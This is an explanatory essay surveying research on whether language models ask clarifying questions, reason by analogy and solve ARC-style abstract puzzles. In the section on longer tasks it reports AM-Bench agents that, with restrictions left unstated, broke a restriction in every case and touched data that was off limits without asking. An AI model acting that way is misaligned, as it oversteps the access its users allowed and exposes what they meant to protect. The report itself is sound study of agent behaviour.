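Suppose an assistant's wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of the user's time and asking a question takes 1 minute. At a 30% chance of error, guessing wastes 3 minutes on average (0.3 × 10), so the assistant should ask. At 5%, it wastes half a minute on average, so the assistant should guess. The break-even point is 10%. If a wrong guess would delete 600 minutes of work, the break-even point falls to one in 600, and even a confident assistant should ask first.

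The rule assumes that asking resolves the ambiguity. If the user can answer the question only half the time, asking prevents only half of the expected loss. At a 15% chance of error, guessing then loses 1.5 minutes on average, but a question would save only 0.75 minutes and take 1, so it isn't worth asking. An assistant therefore has to estimate roughly how likely it is to be wrong, how bad the error would be and what the user can tell it. It may also have options that take less of the user's time, such as stating its assumption or answering under two readings at once.

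*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes extra questions in its scores. K2-Think V2 found out what the user meant fairly often, but it took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. DeepSeek V4 Flash did well with short conversations.

Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (2026) measured how often they accepted a paragraph that violated what they had been told to look for. They accepted it in 66% of cases when the model had asked clarifying questions beforehand, and in 57% when it had not. They also reported the error less often after questions, in 30% of cases compared with 38%. Perhaps people assume that a machine that asks good questions has understood the answers. If so, the rule above understates the downside of asking.

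### Questions with more than one answer

The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is ambiguous because Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. AmbigQA is a dataset of such questions, each paired with clear rewritings and their answers. It has become a standard test of what models do when a question is unclear.

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used it to test whole conversations. For each reading of each question, they listed the details that identify that reading, such as the year of the film. A second language model then played a user who had that reading in mind and could reveal only the listed details. If the tested model answered under the wrong reading, the simulated user corrected it. If the model asked about a listed detail, the user answered. If it asked about anything else, the user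 told it to use its best judgment. The team counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions as errors.

GPT-5.4 completed about 32% of the conversations without any of these errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 31%. Neither model was told that the questions were ambiguous, and both usually just answered.

These figures are close to what guessing would produce. The test has 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings in total, and each reading counts equally. A machine that never asked for clarification and always answered under one valid reading would match the simulated user once per question, or in 31% of conversations. So GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from its ability to ask. It might do better with real users, because most people who ask an ambiguous question probably have the most popular reading in mind.

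The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity. Its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but its repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. The average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the share of conversations without errors fell to about 25%. The model sometimes asked whether it had understood correctly when it already had, and sometimes asked about ever finer distinctions within a point the user had already settled. A more careful instruction, based on mistakes in earlier conversations, raised the error-free share to only 39%.

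Dutta and colleagues score a reply that covers several readings as a series of separate guesses, which is debatable. Such a reply may well be the best one to a question about a film, since reading two names takes less time than answering a clarifying question.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) suggests that models often fail to act on ambiguity they can recognise. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each one was ambiguous. But they typically answered more than 95% of the time when given the questions directly. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made requests for clarification rarer still.

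Su and Cardie tested models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their exact rates are out of date. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the habit of answering at once persists in newer models. The "knowing" in their title also slightly overstates what the models could do. Most were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly identifying roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

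A model can also miss an ambiguity because it lacks the facts. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, distinguish "world ambiguity", all the valid answers to a question, from "model ambiguity", the valid answers that a particular model has learned. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has no basis for asking which film the user means. To estimate what a model has learned, they prompt it for every plausible answer, have it write a clearer question for each, and check whether it gives the same answer to that question. Larger models had learned more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. Models with more knowledge should therefore detect more ambiguities, though they would still have to mention them.

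### Unclear instructions for longer tasks

A wrong guess about a film wastes a few seconds. The consequences are far worse when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running programs, editing files or searching the web.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on 500 real software problems. The agents got either the full description of a problem, a summary without the important details, or the same summary with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full description. Without explicit encouragement, the agents didn't ask questions. When the researchers required them to, their success rates rose by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. A 74% relative gain would take an agent from solving 20 problems in a hundred to solving about 35. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description.

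The agents were worse at telling when they needed to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete from incomplete descriptions with 89% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 84%, but the other four models did poorly. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and some may have seen the problems during training, which would make the missing details easier to guess.

Newer agents still rarely ask clarifying questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, on 48 tasks such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, but in only 12.5% when the instructions left out the goal. The lower figure understates their ability, because nobody answered their questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed. Huang and colleagues estimate that with full answers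 the rate would have been 36.6%.

When the instructions didn't specify which data or actions were off limits, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, as many as before, but broke a restriction every time, so their success rate was zero. A person couldn't obey an unstated rule either, but a careful employee might ask before opening files that look confidential. The agents seldom asked in these cases.

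*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) offers an explanation. An ambiguous request contains its competing readings, so a model can notice them in the text, but nothing in an incomplete request points to what is missing. For example, someone with kidney disease might ask how much of a painkiller to take without mentioning the disease, and the question would still seem clear. A model can fill the gap with a typical value and sound confident, and that assumption then affects everything that follows.

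The effect shows up clearly in research agents, which search the literature and write reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what real researchers leave out of their initial queries, then removed the same kinds of detail from test questions. One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with the drug tranexamic acid. When the mention of tonsils was removed, an agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. Across the tests, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so users could receive a well-sourced report on the wrong subject.

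On the vaguest queries, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the test. In 55% to 74% of runs, it showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Two smaller models built for this kind of research asked in 2% or fewer. Part of the loss in quality was unavoidable unless the agent asked questions, because the scoring still required details it had never received.

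### People often guess too

Rarely asking for clarification is a fault only if asking would have been better. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models and found that people also seldom ask when the wording is ambiguous. Speakers often seem to leave things ambiguous on purpose, to save effort, and listeners cope. When people do ask, they tend to act first and then check whether they got it right. The models didn't check this way, though reasoning models asked more questions than the others.

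Copying when people ask for clarification may not be the best policy for a machine, because the two are unsure about different things. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, found that a model's uncertainty in a collaborative task did not match the moments when people asked for clarification, and that the system did better when it asked based on its own uncertainty.

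Newer models show some of this self-knowledge. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5-mini had to pick out the object that a description referred to. It was right 91% of the time overall but only 71% on the items it asked questions about, so it was asking about the harder ones. But its results did not improve when people answered its questions, so knowing when to ask is evidently a separate skill from using the answer.

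Huang and colleagues compared machines only with other machines, as did Dutta and colleagues, so this evidence includes no human score for the agent tasks. Current agents clearly lose a lot by not asking, but we don't know how much a typical person would lose in the same position.

### A missing ability or a habit from training?

Su and Cardie suspect that models stay silent about ambiguity because of what training rewards. They didn't test this, but the reasoning is plausible. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average, while a question earns nothing, so training favours guessing however unsure the model is. Human raters who compare single replies also favour guessing, because a question on its own looks less helpful than an answer. If the scoring covered the whole conversation, a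 question that raised the chance of success to 90% would score much higher than a guess, even after a small deduction for the user's trouble.

Researchers have tried changing what models are rewarded for. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method that judges a question by what happens after the user answers it. Models trained this way gave better answers than models trained on ratings of single replies, and they learned when a question was worth asking. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model better at declining questions it could not answer as posed and saying what was missing. This ability improved far more than its accuracy on ordinary questions, which is what one would expect if training had mainly changed a habit.

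Small models can learn to ask clarifying questions too. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that hiding details from software problems cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a model with only eight billion parameters to question a simulated user before the agent began, rewarding questions that concerned important details and that a user could realistically answer. A user can answer "What URL appears in the error message?" but usually can't answer a question about a program's internal state. With the small model's help, the agent solved 36.8% of the problems. GPT-5's questions helped the agent just as much, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions on average, compared with 3.0 for the small model.

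Other results do point to missing skills. When instructed to clarify, GPT-5.4 asked many useless questions, so it needed more than permission to ask. Some models lack the information to identify the alternatives, and GPT-5-mini did no better after receiving answers.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing a model's incentives and measuring how often it asks for clarification on both unclear and clear requests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model asks for clarification on 10% of unclear requests and 2% of clear ones. If a new instruction or a short period of training raises these to 80% and 5%, the model could already tell the two apart and had merely learned not to ask. If they rise to 80% and 75%, the model asks more often but still can't tell them apart. The AmbigQA conversations can't separate the explanations, because all their questions were ambiguous.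 *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when a question's benefit outweighs its drawbacks, tests both vague and clear instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether it needed to ask in about 84% of all cases, including clear ones.

It would also help to state in the instructions how serious an error would be, and see whether the model asks more questions when errors are more serious. Another useful check would be to train a model on one kind of task and test it on another, because a general ability to notice gaps should carry over, unlike a memorised list of things to ask about.

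Disagreement between language models may already offer a source of training examples that needs no human labelling. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) give the same request to several models and measure how much their answers differ. Answers tend to vary more when a request is vague, so disagreement can identify requests that need a clarifying question. But the models may all make the same unfounded assumption and agree, so Yang and colleagues have another model judge separately whether a request leaves out something essential.

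The evidence so far suggests that models' failure to ask clarifying questions is mostly a habit, since instructions and modest amounts of training change it quickly. Asking only the useful questions is a skill that current models have in part and that training improves. Neither problem looks permanent. No machine will ever reliably guess a detail that exists only in the user's head, but no person can do that either, and both can ask for it.

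## Can machines now reason by analogy in words and symbols?

Language models now solve many analogy problems in words and symbols about as well as people do. Researchers disagree about how general this ability is, because models from 2022 to 2024 often failed when the format of a problem changed slightly. There is much less evidence that models can find useful analogies without being asked.

### Letter strings and Copycat

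If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to? This is an easier version of Hofstadter's puzzle about XYZ. Most people answer *ijl*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

The string *mrrjjj* is harder. Changing only the last letter gives *mrrjjk*, which breaks up the three *j*s. Treating each run of equal letters as a unit gives *mrrkkk*, which is better, but *m*, *r* and *j* don't follow one another in the alphabet as *a*, *b* and *c* do. The lengths of the runs do form a sequence of one, two and three, so the last run should grow to four letters, giving *mrrjjjj*. To find this answer, the solver has to replace the obvious description of the string, based on the alphabet, with one based on the lengths of its runs.

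Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell designed Copycat to make such changes of description. It starts with the bare letters and a network of concepts, such as "letter", "group", "successor", "first" and "last". Many small programs called codelets then work on the strings in a partly random order. One codelet may link two neighbouring *j*s because they are the same, another may join all three into a group, and another may pair the *c* of *abc* with that group. Each structure they build raises the activity of the concepts involved, and active concepts launch more codelets to search for further examples, so building one group makes the program search more for others.

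Pairing a single *c* with a group of *j*s means letting the concept "letter" slip into the related concept "group". The rule "replace the last letter with its successor" then becomes "replace the last group with its successor", which gives *mrrkkk*. In the XYZ puzzle, "last" slips into "first" and "successor" into "predecessor".

Copycat also computes a number called the temperature, which is high when the structures built so far fit together badly. At a high temperature the program chooses almost at random and easily breaks up what it has built. As the structures improve, the temperature falls and the choices become less random. On *mrrjjj* the program usually answered *mrrkkk*. It reached *mrrjjjj* in only a small share of runs, but those runs ended at a lower temperature, so by the program's own measure this was the better answer.

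Copycat showed that a machine could change its description of a problem while solving it, but it could use only the concepts about letter strings that its builders had entered by hand. The Structure-Mapping Engine, based on Gentner's theory of analogy, can compare many kinds of situations. It discards any match that pairs one item with two partners, as Donvito and Lieto (2026) explain in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*. But the engine needs descriptions that a person or another program has already divided into objects and relations. A language model works on ordinary text, so it needs neither a list of concepts nor a prepared description.

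### Adding and subtracting words

Before language models could answer analogy questions directly, researchers tried to solve them by arithmetic. Programs such as word2vec, from 2013, learned a fixed list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in text. To complete "man is to king as woman is to what?", one takes the numbers for "king", subtracts those for "man", adds those for "woman" and looks for the word whose numbers are closest to the result. The famous answer is "queen". Drawn as points, the four words should form a parallelogram.

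Suppose each word has two numbers, roughly for royalty and gender. In this invented example, king is (5, 1), man is (1, 1), woman is (1, 1.6) and queen is (4.2, 2). Then king minus man plus woman is (5, 1.6). That point is 0.6 from "king" and 0.89 from "queen", so the nearest word is "king". The program returns "queen" only because the usual procedure excludes the three words in the question.

Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that this often happens with real word lists too. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) review this and other faults. One is that the similarity of the given words to each other often predicts whether the arithmetic will succeed. "Queen" is close to "king", so a program could answer correctly by picking a word near "king" and ignoring the relation. The arithmetic was therefore much weaker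 evidence of analogy than its most famous example suggested.

Liu and colleagues also compared people's answers with those of six newer language models on 846 word analogies. They asked 390 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the answers preserved the relation. Five of the six models got slightly higher average ratings than people. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, both reasoning models, scored 0.18 and 0.17 points above people. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models answered "shock", which raters scored at 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", got 5.62.

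The models' lead came mostly from a long tail of poor human answers, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each side. So the models were more consistent than the human volunteers, but their typical answer was no better. Copying can't easily explain the result, because many of the models' answers, including some of the best-rated, never appeared among the human ones. The models' answers also fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, but Liu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of word vectors, so it doesn't show that the models do this arithmetic internally.

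### GPT-3 against the students

The best-known claim that language models reason by analogy comes from three psychologists, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022). In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they compared GPT-3 with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of problem: letter strings (57 people), word analogies (57), short stories (54) and a new test with grids of digits (40). They did not train the model on any of these tasks or show it any worked examples.

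The grids imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test made of shapes. A simple grid has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 followed by a blank, so the answer is 6. Harder ones combine up to three rules. GPT-3's odds of producing the right answer were 1.88 times the students' odds on the grids and 1.76 times on letter strings. If the students had got half the letter strings right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right.

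GPT-3 also tended to struggle with the same problems as the students. Both did worse when the second string differed from the first in more ways, for example by running backwards or doubling each letter. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on most of the word analogies, but on the stories its odds of answering correctly were about a third of theirs. In a paper also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later repeated part of the work with Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download, and confirmed the effects on the digit grids.

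Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to find and extend relational patterns. They had invented the digit grids for the experiment, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. But it might still have relied on features of the format, such as the ordinary alphabet, which appears often in its training text.

### A new alphabet

Damian Hodel and Jevin West were the first to test this by changing the alphabet. In *Response* (2023), they used a made-up order of letters and larger steps between letters. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply on nearly all types of problem, while people's stayed high.

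Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Mitchell had earlier worked on Copycat. The study used 28 alphabets made by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, and others made of symbols that are not letters. Each problem included its full alphabet. The researchers gave 14 problems each to 263 people, and the same kinds of problem to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

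The results below are averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. The rows show how many extra differences, such as a reversed order, separate the second string from the first.

| Extra differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

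The first row matters most. On these simple problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. On the harder problems everyone did badly, so there was less room for a gap. (GPT-3's score in the second row also leaves out the symbol alphabets, which makes it look a little better.)

When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came next in a given alphabet, it was right every time. It was nearly as good at naming the preceding letter, so the models had not simply misunderstood the new alphabets.

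They also changed the digit grids. When they replaced the digits with symbols, people and models did about as well as before. But when the blank could be anywhere in the grid, instead of always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was, so it had apparently learned to continue a pattern at its end better than to fill a gap in the middle.

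### Was it a test of counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) and published a revised version under the same title in 2025. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. A solver must convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and language models are known to be poor at counting the items in a list.

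One of their problems uses this alphabet:

x y l k w b f z t n, followed by j r q a h v g m and then the other eight letters

If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to? The first three letters stay the same. The last letter moves two steps forward, because in this alphabet v is followed by g and then m. The letter f is followed by z and then t, so the answer is k w b t.

In the experiment, 99 people solved problems with steps of one and 97 others solved problems with steps of two. GPT-4 on its own got 21.7% right, far below the human score. Webb and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They didn't tell it to use code or that positions mattered, but it often wrote a program that looked up each letter's place in the alphabet. With code, it did about as well as people. When they told the same version not to run code, its score fell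 to 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning in words also helped, but it still scored well below people.

The preprint's breakdown shows an uneven recovery. With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems. It got 19 of 20 right when the last letter moved forward, as in the example above. But it solved none of the 20 problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter, and only 6 of the 20 that required sorting. According to Webb and colleagues, people's scores followed a broadly similar pattern.

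Some of these errors are arguably valid answers. In one sorting problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j the same way. Sorting by the new alphabet gives j r q a h, the official answer. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, about the same share as for people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

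Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, answering that a solver can see what comes after b without knowing that b is the sixth letter of an alphabet. The solver needs only the idea of a successor, and the new alphabets were meant to test whether a model could apply that idea in a new setting. Lewis and Mitchell also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string problems. A program that turns letters into numbers converts an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Webb and colleagues reply that people do this too, and that it is much of what analogy is for.

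Lewis and Mitchell have the stronger argument about counting on the simplest problems, since a step of one requires no counting. But the solver must do more than name the next letter on request. It must first recognise that one given letter follows another. Webb and colleagues tested a similar skill in their own alphabet. They asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, up to two steps in either direction, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. So GPT-4 may have lacked a small skill that the analogy depends on, even if "counting" is not quite the right name for it.

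But the counting explanation doesn't cover the digit grids. Moving the blank adds nothing to count, yet GPT-4's score fell by 33 percentage points. This is the best evidence in the dispute that these models' ability depended on a familiar layout.

The remaining dispute is partly about what to call the ability. Webb and colleagues want to separate analogy from the other skills a test requires, as psychologists do when they test young children. Lewis and Mitchell expect a general ability to survive small changes in the problem. Another question is whether GPT-4 with a code tool is still the system being tested. This hardly matters for the claim that machines can now draw analogies, because a network and the programs it writes are together a machine, but it matters a good deal for whether the network reasons as people do. Equal scores can't show that it does, because two systems can give the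 same answers by different methods, as Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*.

All the scores in this dispute come from models released between 2022 and early 2024, none of which was a reasoning model. Since writing out steps already helped GPT-4 somewhat, and reasoning models get far more training in this, the old scores probably understate what current models can do with a shuffled alphabet. This is a guess until someone repeats the experiment with them. Donvito and Lieto wrote in 2026 that no systematic assessment of newer systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor was available. That was slightly too sweeping, since there are recent results for stories.

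### Stories that look alike

Stories can test whether a solver can ignore surface details. In one problem from a set of 18 that Gentner and others wrote for people, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects that they are rotten and wants to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. In one candidate story, a girl called Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but she can't afford them and is disappointed. In the other, Cindy wants the records, can't afford them and then decides that they are probably boring. Both candidates have the same girl, shop and lack of money, but only in the first does her doubt lead to the attempt, as it does for Julius.

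Lewis and Mitchell gave these problems to 245 people and to GPT-4. People chose the right story 78% of the time, whichever candidate came first. GPT-4 was right in all 18 cases when the correct story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. The order would not affect a solver that compared the stories only by structure.

They also noticed that the correct story often matched the original almost sentence by sentence, so a solver could pick it without following the causes. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4 lost more, but with 18 stories the difference could easily be chance, and it still did about as well as people. The effect of order is therefore better evidence of a weakness than the effect of paraphrasing.

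McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. They used 872 short narratives, and two match if they illustrate the same proverb. For instance, a man's account of the hardships of starting a business matches a tale about a village girl who grows stronger through obstacles. Some non-matching stories resemble the original on the surface, and some matching ones don't. The usual format, with one right and one wrong candidate, was too easy in early trials, so the team asked each model to score 20 candidates.

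GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each ranked a matching story above a non-matching one in about 89% of pairs. Two small Llama models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. On a stricter measure of the whole ranking, with a maximum of 1, the two large models scored 0.82 and the small ones 0.35. These figures can't be compared directly with the human scores on the Julius stories, because the tasks differ. But they show that strong recent models can usually match stories by their point rather than by their characters and setting, and that this ability varies widely between models.

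### What happens inside the models

Correct answers alone don't show how a model finds them, so some researchers look at the numbers inside the network. In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues described a three-stage mechanism, using problems with simple patterns of repetition. For example, a model that reads "dax wug dax, fep zim fep, lor pim" should continue with "lor", because the pattern is ABA.

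In the early layers, certain attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel within each layer) compare the words in each group and represent them by their roles. Both uses of "dax" become A because they are the same word, and "wug" becomes B. In the middle layers, other heads work on the roles alone. A and B were followed by A in the earlier groups, so these heads predict another A. In the later layers, a third set of heads looks up which word has the role A in the current group and produces "lor". This is close to how a mathematician uses a variable, and nobody programmed the model to do it.

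Many critics thought neural networks lacked such roles. But the patterns are very simple, and a mechanism for repetition may not extend to relations such as cause and effect.

In *Analogical reasoning inside large language models* (2025), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson looked for how models represent relations such as "opposite". Earlier work had found "function vectors", lists of numbers that represent the task in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Opiełka and colleagues found that these vectors change when the same task appears as multiple choice instead of an open question, so they represent the format as well as the concept. A small set of attention heads did produce a "concept vector" for relations like "opposite" that stayed stable across formats, though models sometimes answered wrongly even when this vector was correct. The researchers found no such vector for "next"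 and "previous", which may help to explain why models had trouble with strange alphabets.

A model can also find the relation but fail to apply it to the new case. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this in three open models, using problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to...". They kept only problems where the model knew who wrote both books and couldn't answer from "*1984* is to" alone, so that the model had the facts but needed the relation to answer.

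They then blocked the flow of information from individual words to the end of the sentence. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers hurt performance a lot. To see what information the model held at these words, the team copied the model's internal numbers for them into another prompt, which made the model describe them in words. Facts about the people and books were present whether or not the model answered correctly. The relation "author of" showed up much less often when the answer was wrong.

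Two repairs helped locate the fault. Replacing the first pair with one that had worked before, such as another author and book, corrected 32% to 38% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. In those cases the model had probably failed to extract the relation. For the remaining errors, the team copied the numbers for the second item, "Jane Austen" in the example, into the word "as", which links the two halves. This corrected another 26% to 38%. In these cases the model seems to have extracted the relation but not passed it on. People, by contrast, usually find the relation hard to identify but fairly easy to apply.

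The second repair probably looks somewhat better than it is, because Lee and colleagues report the combination of layers that worked best. They also tested the repairs on only three relations, in models that are small and old by current standards. Still, the result suggests that some failures come from a weak connection inside the network rather than a missing concept, and further training might strengthen that connection.

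Lee and colleagues also found signs of a mapping in stories. They compared a model's internal numbers for each word in one story with those for each word in another, and counted the pairs in which each word was the other's closest match. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model chose the right story, that story had more of these mutual matches with the original than a misleading story with similar words did. When it chose wrongly, the misleading story usually had more. This looks like a rough version of the mapping between situations that Gentner described, though we can't tell from the counts alone whether the matches cause the choice.

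Results of this kind are easy to overinterpret. McGovern and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of a small Llama model to find lines in sermons that echo each other's structure. The classifier scored 0.93 out of 1, while the small models scored below 0.2 when asked directly. But a rule that used only the distance between lines scored 0.98, so the classifier may have relied largely on position in the text. Its high score may therefore be weak evidence that a model can hold knowledge it fails to use.

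### Finding an analogy without being asked

All these tests supply both halves of the comparison, so they leave out retrieval, the step of noticing that an old situation is relevant to a new one. Keith Holyoak, one of the psychologists who tested GPT-3, gives an example in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* (2025). Without anyone asking him to compare sound with water, a Roman engineer noticed that sound rebounds from barriers much as water waves rebound from the shore, and so arrived at the wave theory of sound.

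In a standard problem psychologists use to study reasoning by analogy, a doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this unaided, but more do if they have first read about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sends small groups down many roads.

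Webb and colleagues tried this on GPT-3. Given only the medical problem, it suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. Given the story of the general first, it found the solution with several weak rays and could explain which parts of the story corresponded to which parts of the problem. But when they added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 went back to its first suggestion, and it used the general's story only after they told it to consider what it had read. GPT-3 could apply an analogy that it had failed to pick out for itself, a pattern that people also show.

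Finding an analogy doesn't guarantee a solution either. In another problem, the solver hears a story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles, then has to move gumballs to an out-of-reach bowl using things like a cardboard tube. GPT-3 could match the parts of the two situations but proposed contraptions that made no physical sense.

These trials were informal, with a few prompts and a model from 2022. GPT-3 had no lasting memory of particular events, so it could draw on a story only while the text was in its prompt. Giving a newer model a store of past cases to search would remove part of this obstacle. But a search that relies on similar wording would tend to miss the story about the general when the question is about a tumour, a mistake people also make.

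Holyoak wrote in February 2025 that no AI had yet come up with an analogy on its own that advanced knowledge. This is an expert's judgment, not an experimental result, and models have changed a great deal since. It is also hard to check, because a good analogy that a model offers unprompted may come from its training text. An experiment could avoid this problem by hiding a newly invented case in a long document, then later setting a problem on a different subject that the case would help to solve, without hinting at the connection. If a model solves the problem much more often with the case in the document than without it, it has found the analogy by itself. If the case helps only when the model is given a hint, the weakness is in retrieval.

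Holyoak's other reason for doubt is that models only respond to problems that people set. This is partly because of how people use them. A company could instruct a model to read papers from two fields and report any parallels. A person would still have made the general request, but the model would have to find each analogy itself, which is the ability in question.

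## Can machines now infer abstract rules from unfamiliar puzzles?

The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the best-known tests of this ability, including a set of games on which every model scored below 1% in March 2026. It is less clear whether they find the same rules that people do. Most of these scores also come from puzzles presented as text.

### A few grids and a hidden rule

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the left grid of every pair into the right one. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this toy version, each grid is a row of five squares, 0 stands for black and every other digit for a colour:

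- 0 0 4 0 0 becomes 0 0 4 4 4
- 0 7 0 0 0 becomes 0 7 7 7 7
- 2 0 0 0 0 becomes what?

The answer is 2 2 2 2 2, because the rule extends the coloured square to the right-hand edge. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and an answer counts only if every square is correct.

Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much skill it already has. A chess program may play superbly because its makers gave it years of computing time on chess, but its play doesn't show how fast it would learn another game. So each ARC task has its own rule and only a few examples. The tasks also assume very little knowledge, mainly about objects, small numbers and basic geometry. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chollet's argument that these assumptions are close to what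 people are born with, which makes it fair to compare people with machines.

Most people can solve many of the puzzles, but not all of the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers of the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. The average person scored 64% on a somewhat easier public set. The common claim that "humans can solve every task" in these tests means that at least one person solved each task, and a typical person would not solve them all.

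The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. It calls the original test ARC-AGI-1 and has added two successors. It reports the best scores only on unpublished tasks, so that models can't memorise the answers.

### What raised the scores

Language models did very badly at first. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Three methods raised the scores.

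Program search treats the hidden rule as a short computer program. The software tries many programs, keeps those that turn every example input grid into the matching output grid, and runs one of them on the new grid. This becomes difficult as programs get longer, because the number of candidates grows so fast. With 20 basic operations, there are 8,000 programs of three steps, which a computer can check quickly, but 25.6 billion programs of eight steps. Newer methods therefore use a language model to suggest likely programs and revise the most promising ones. ARC Prize reports that a paper on this approach by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer took second place in its 2025 paper awards.

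Training at test time adjusts the network itself by training it briefly on a puzzle's examples before it answers. Three pairs are too few to learn much from, so the software makes more by altering them. Rotating and mirroring a grid gives eight versions, so three pairs become 24, and swapping colours gives many more. The best program in the 2024 competition combined this method with a language model that its makers had already trained on similar puzzles. It scored about 54%, short of the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize.

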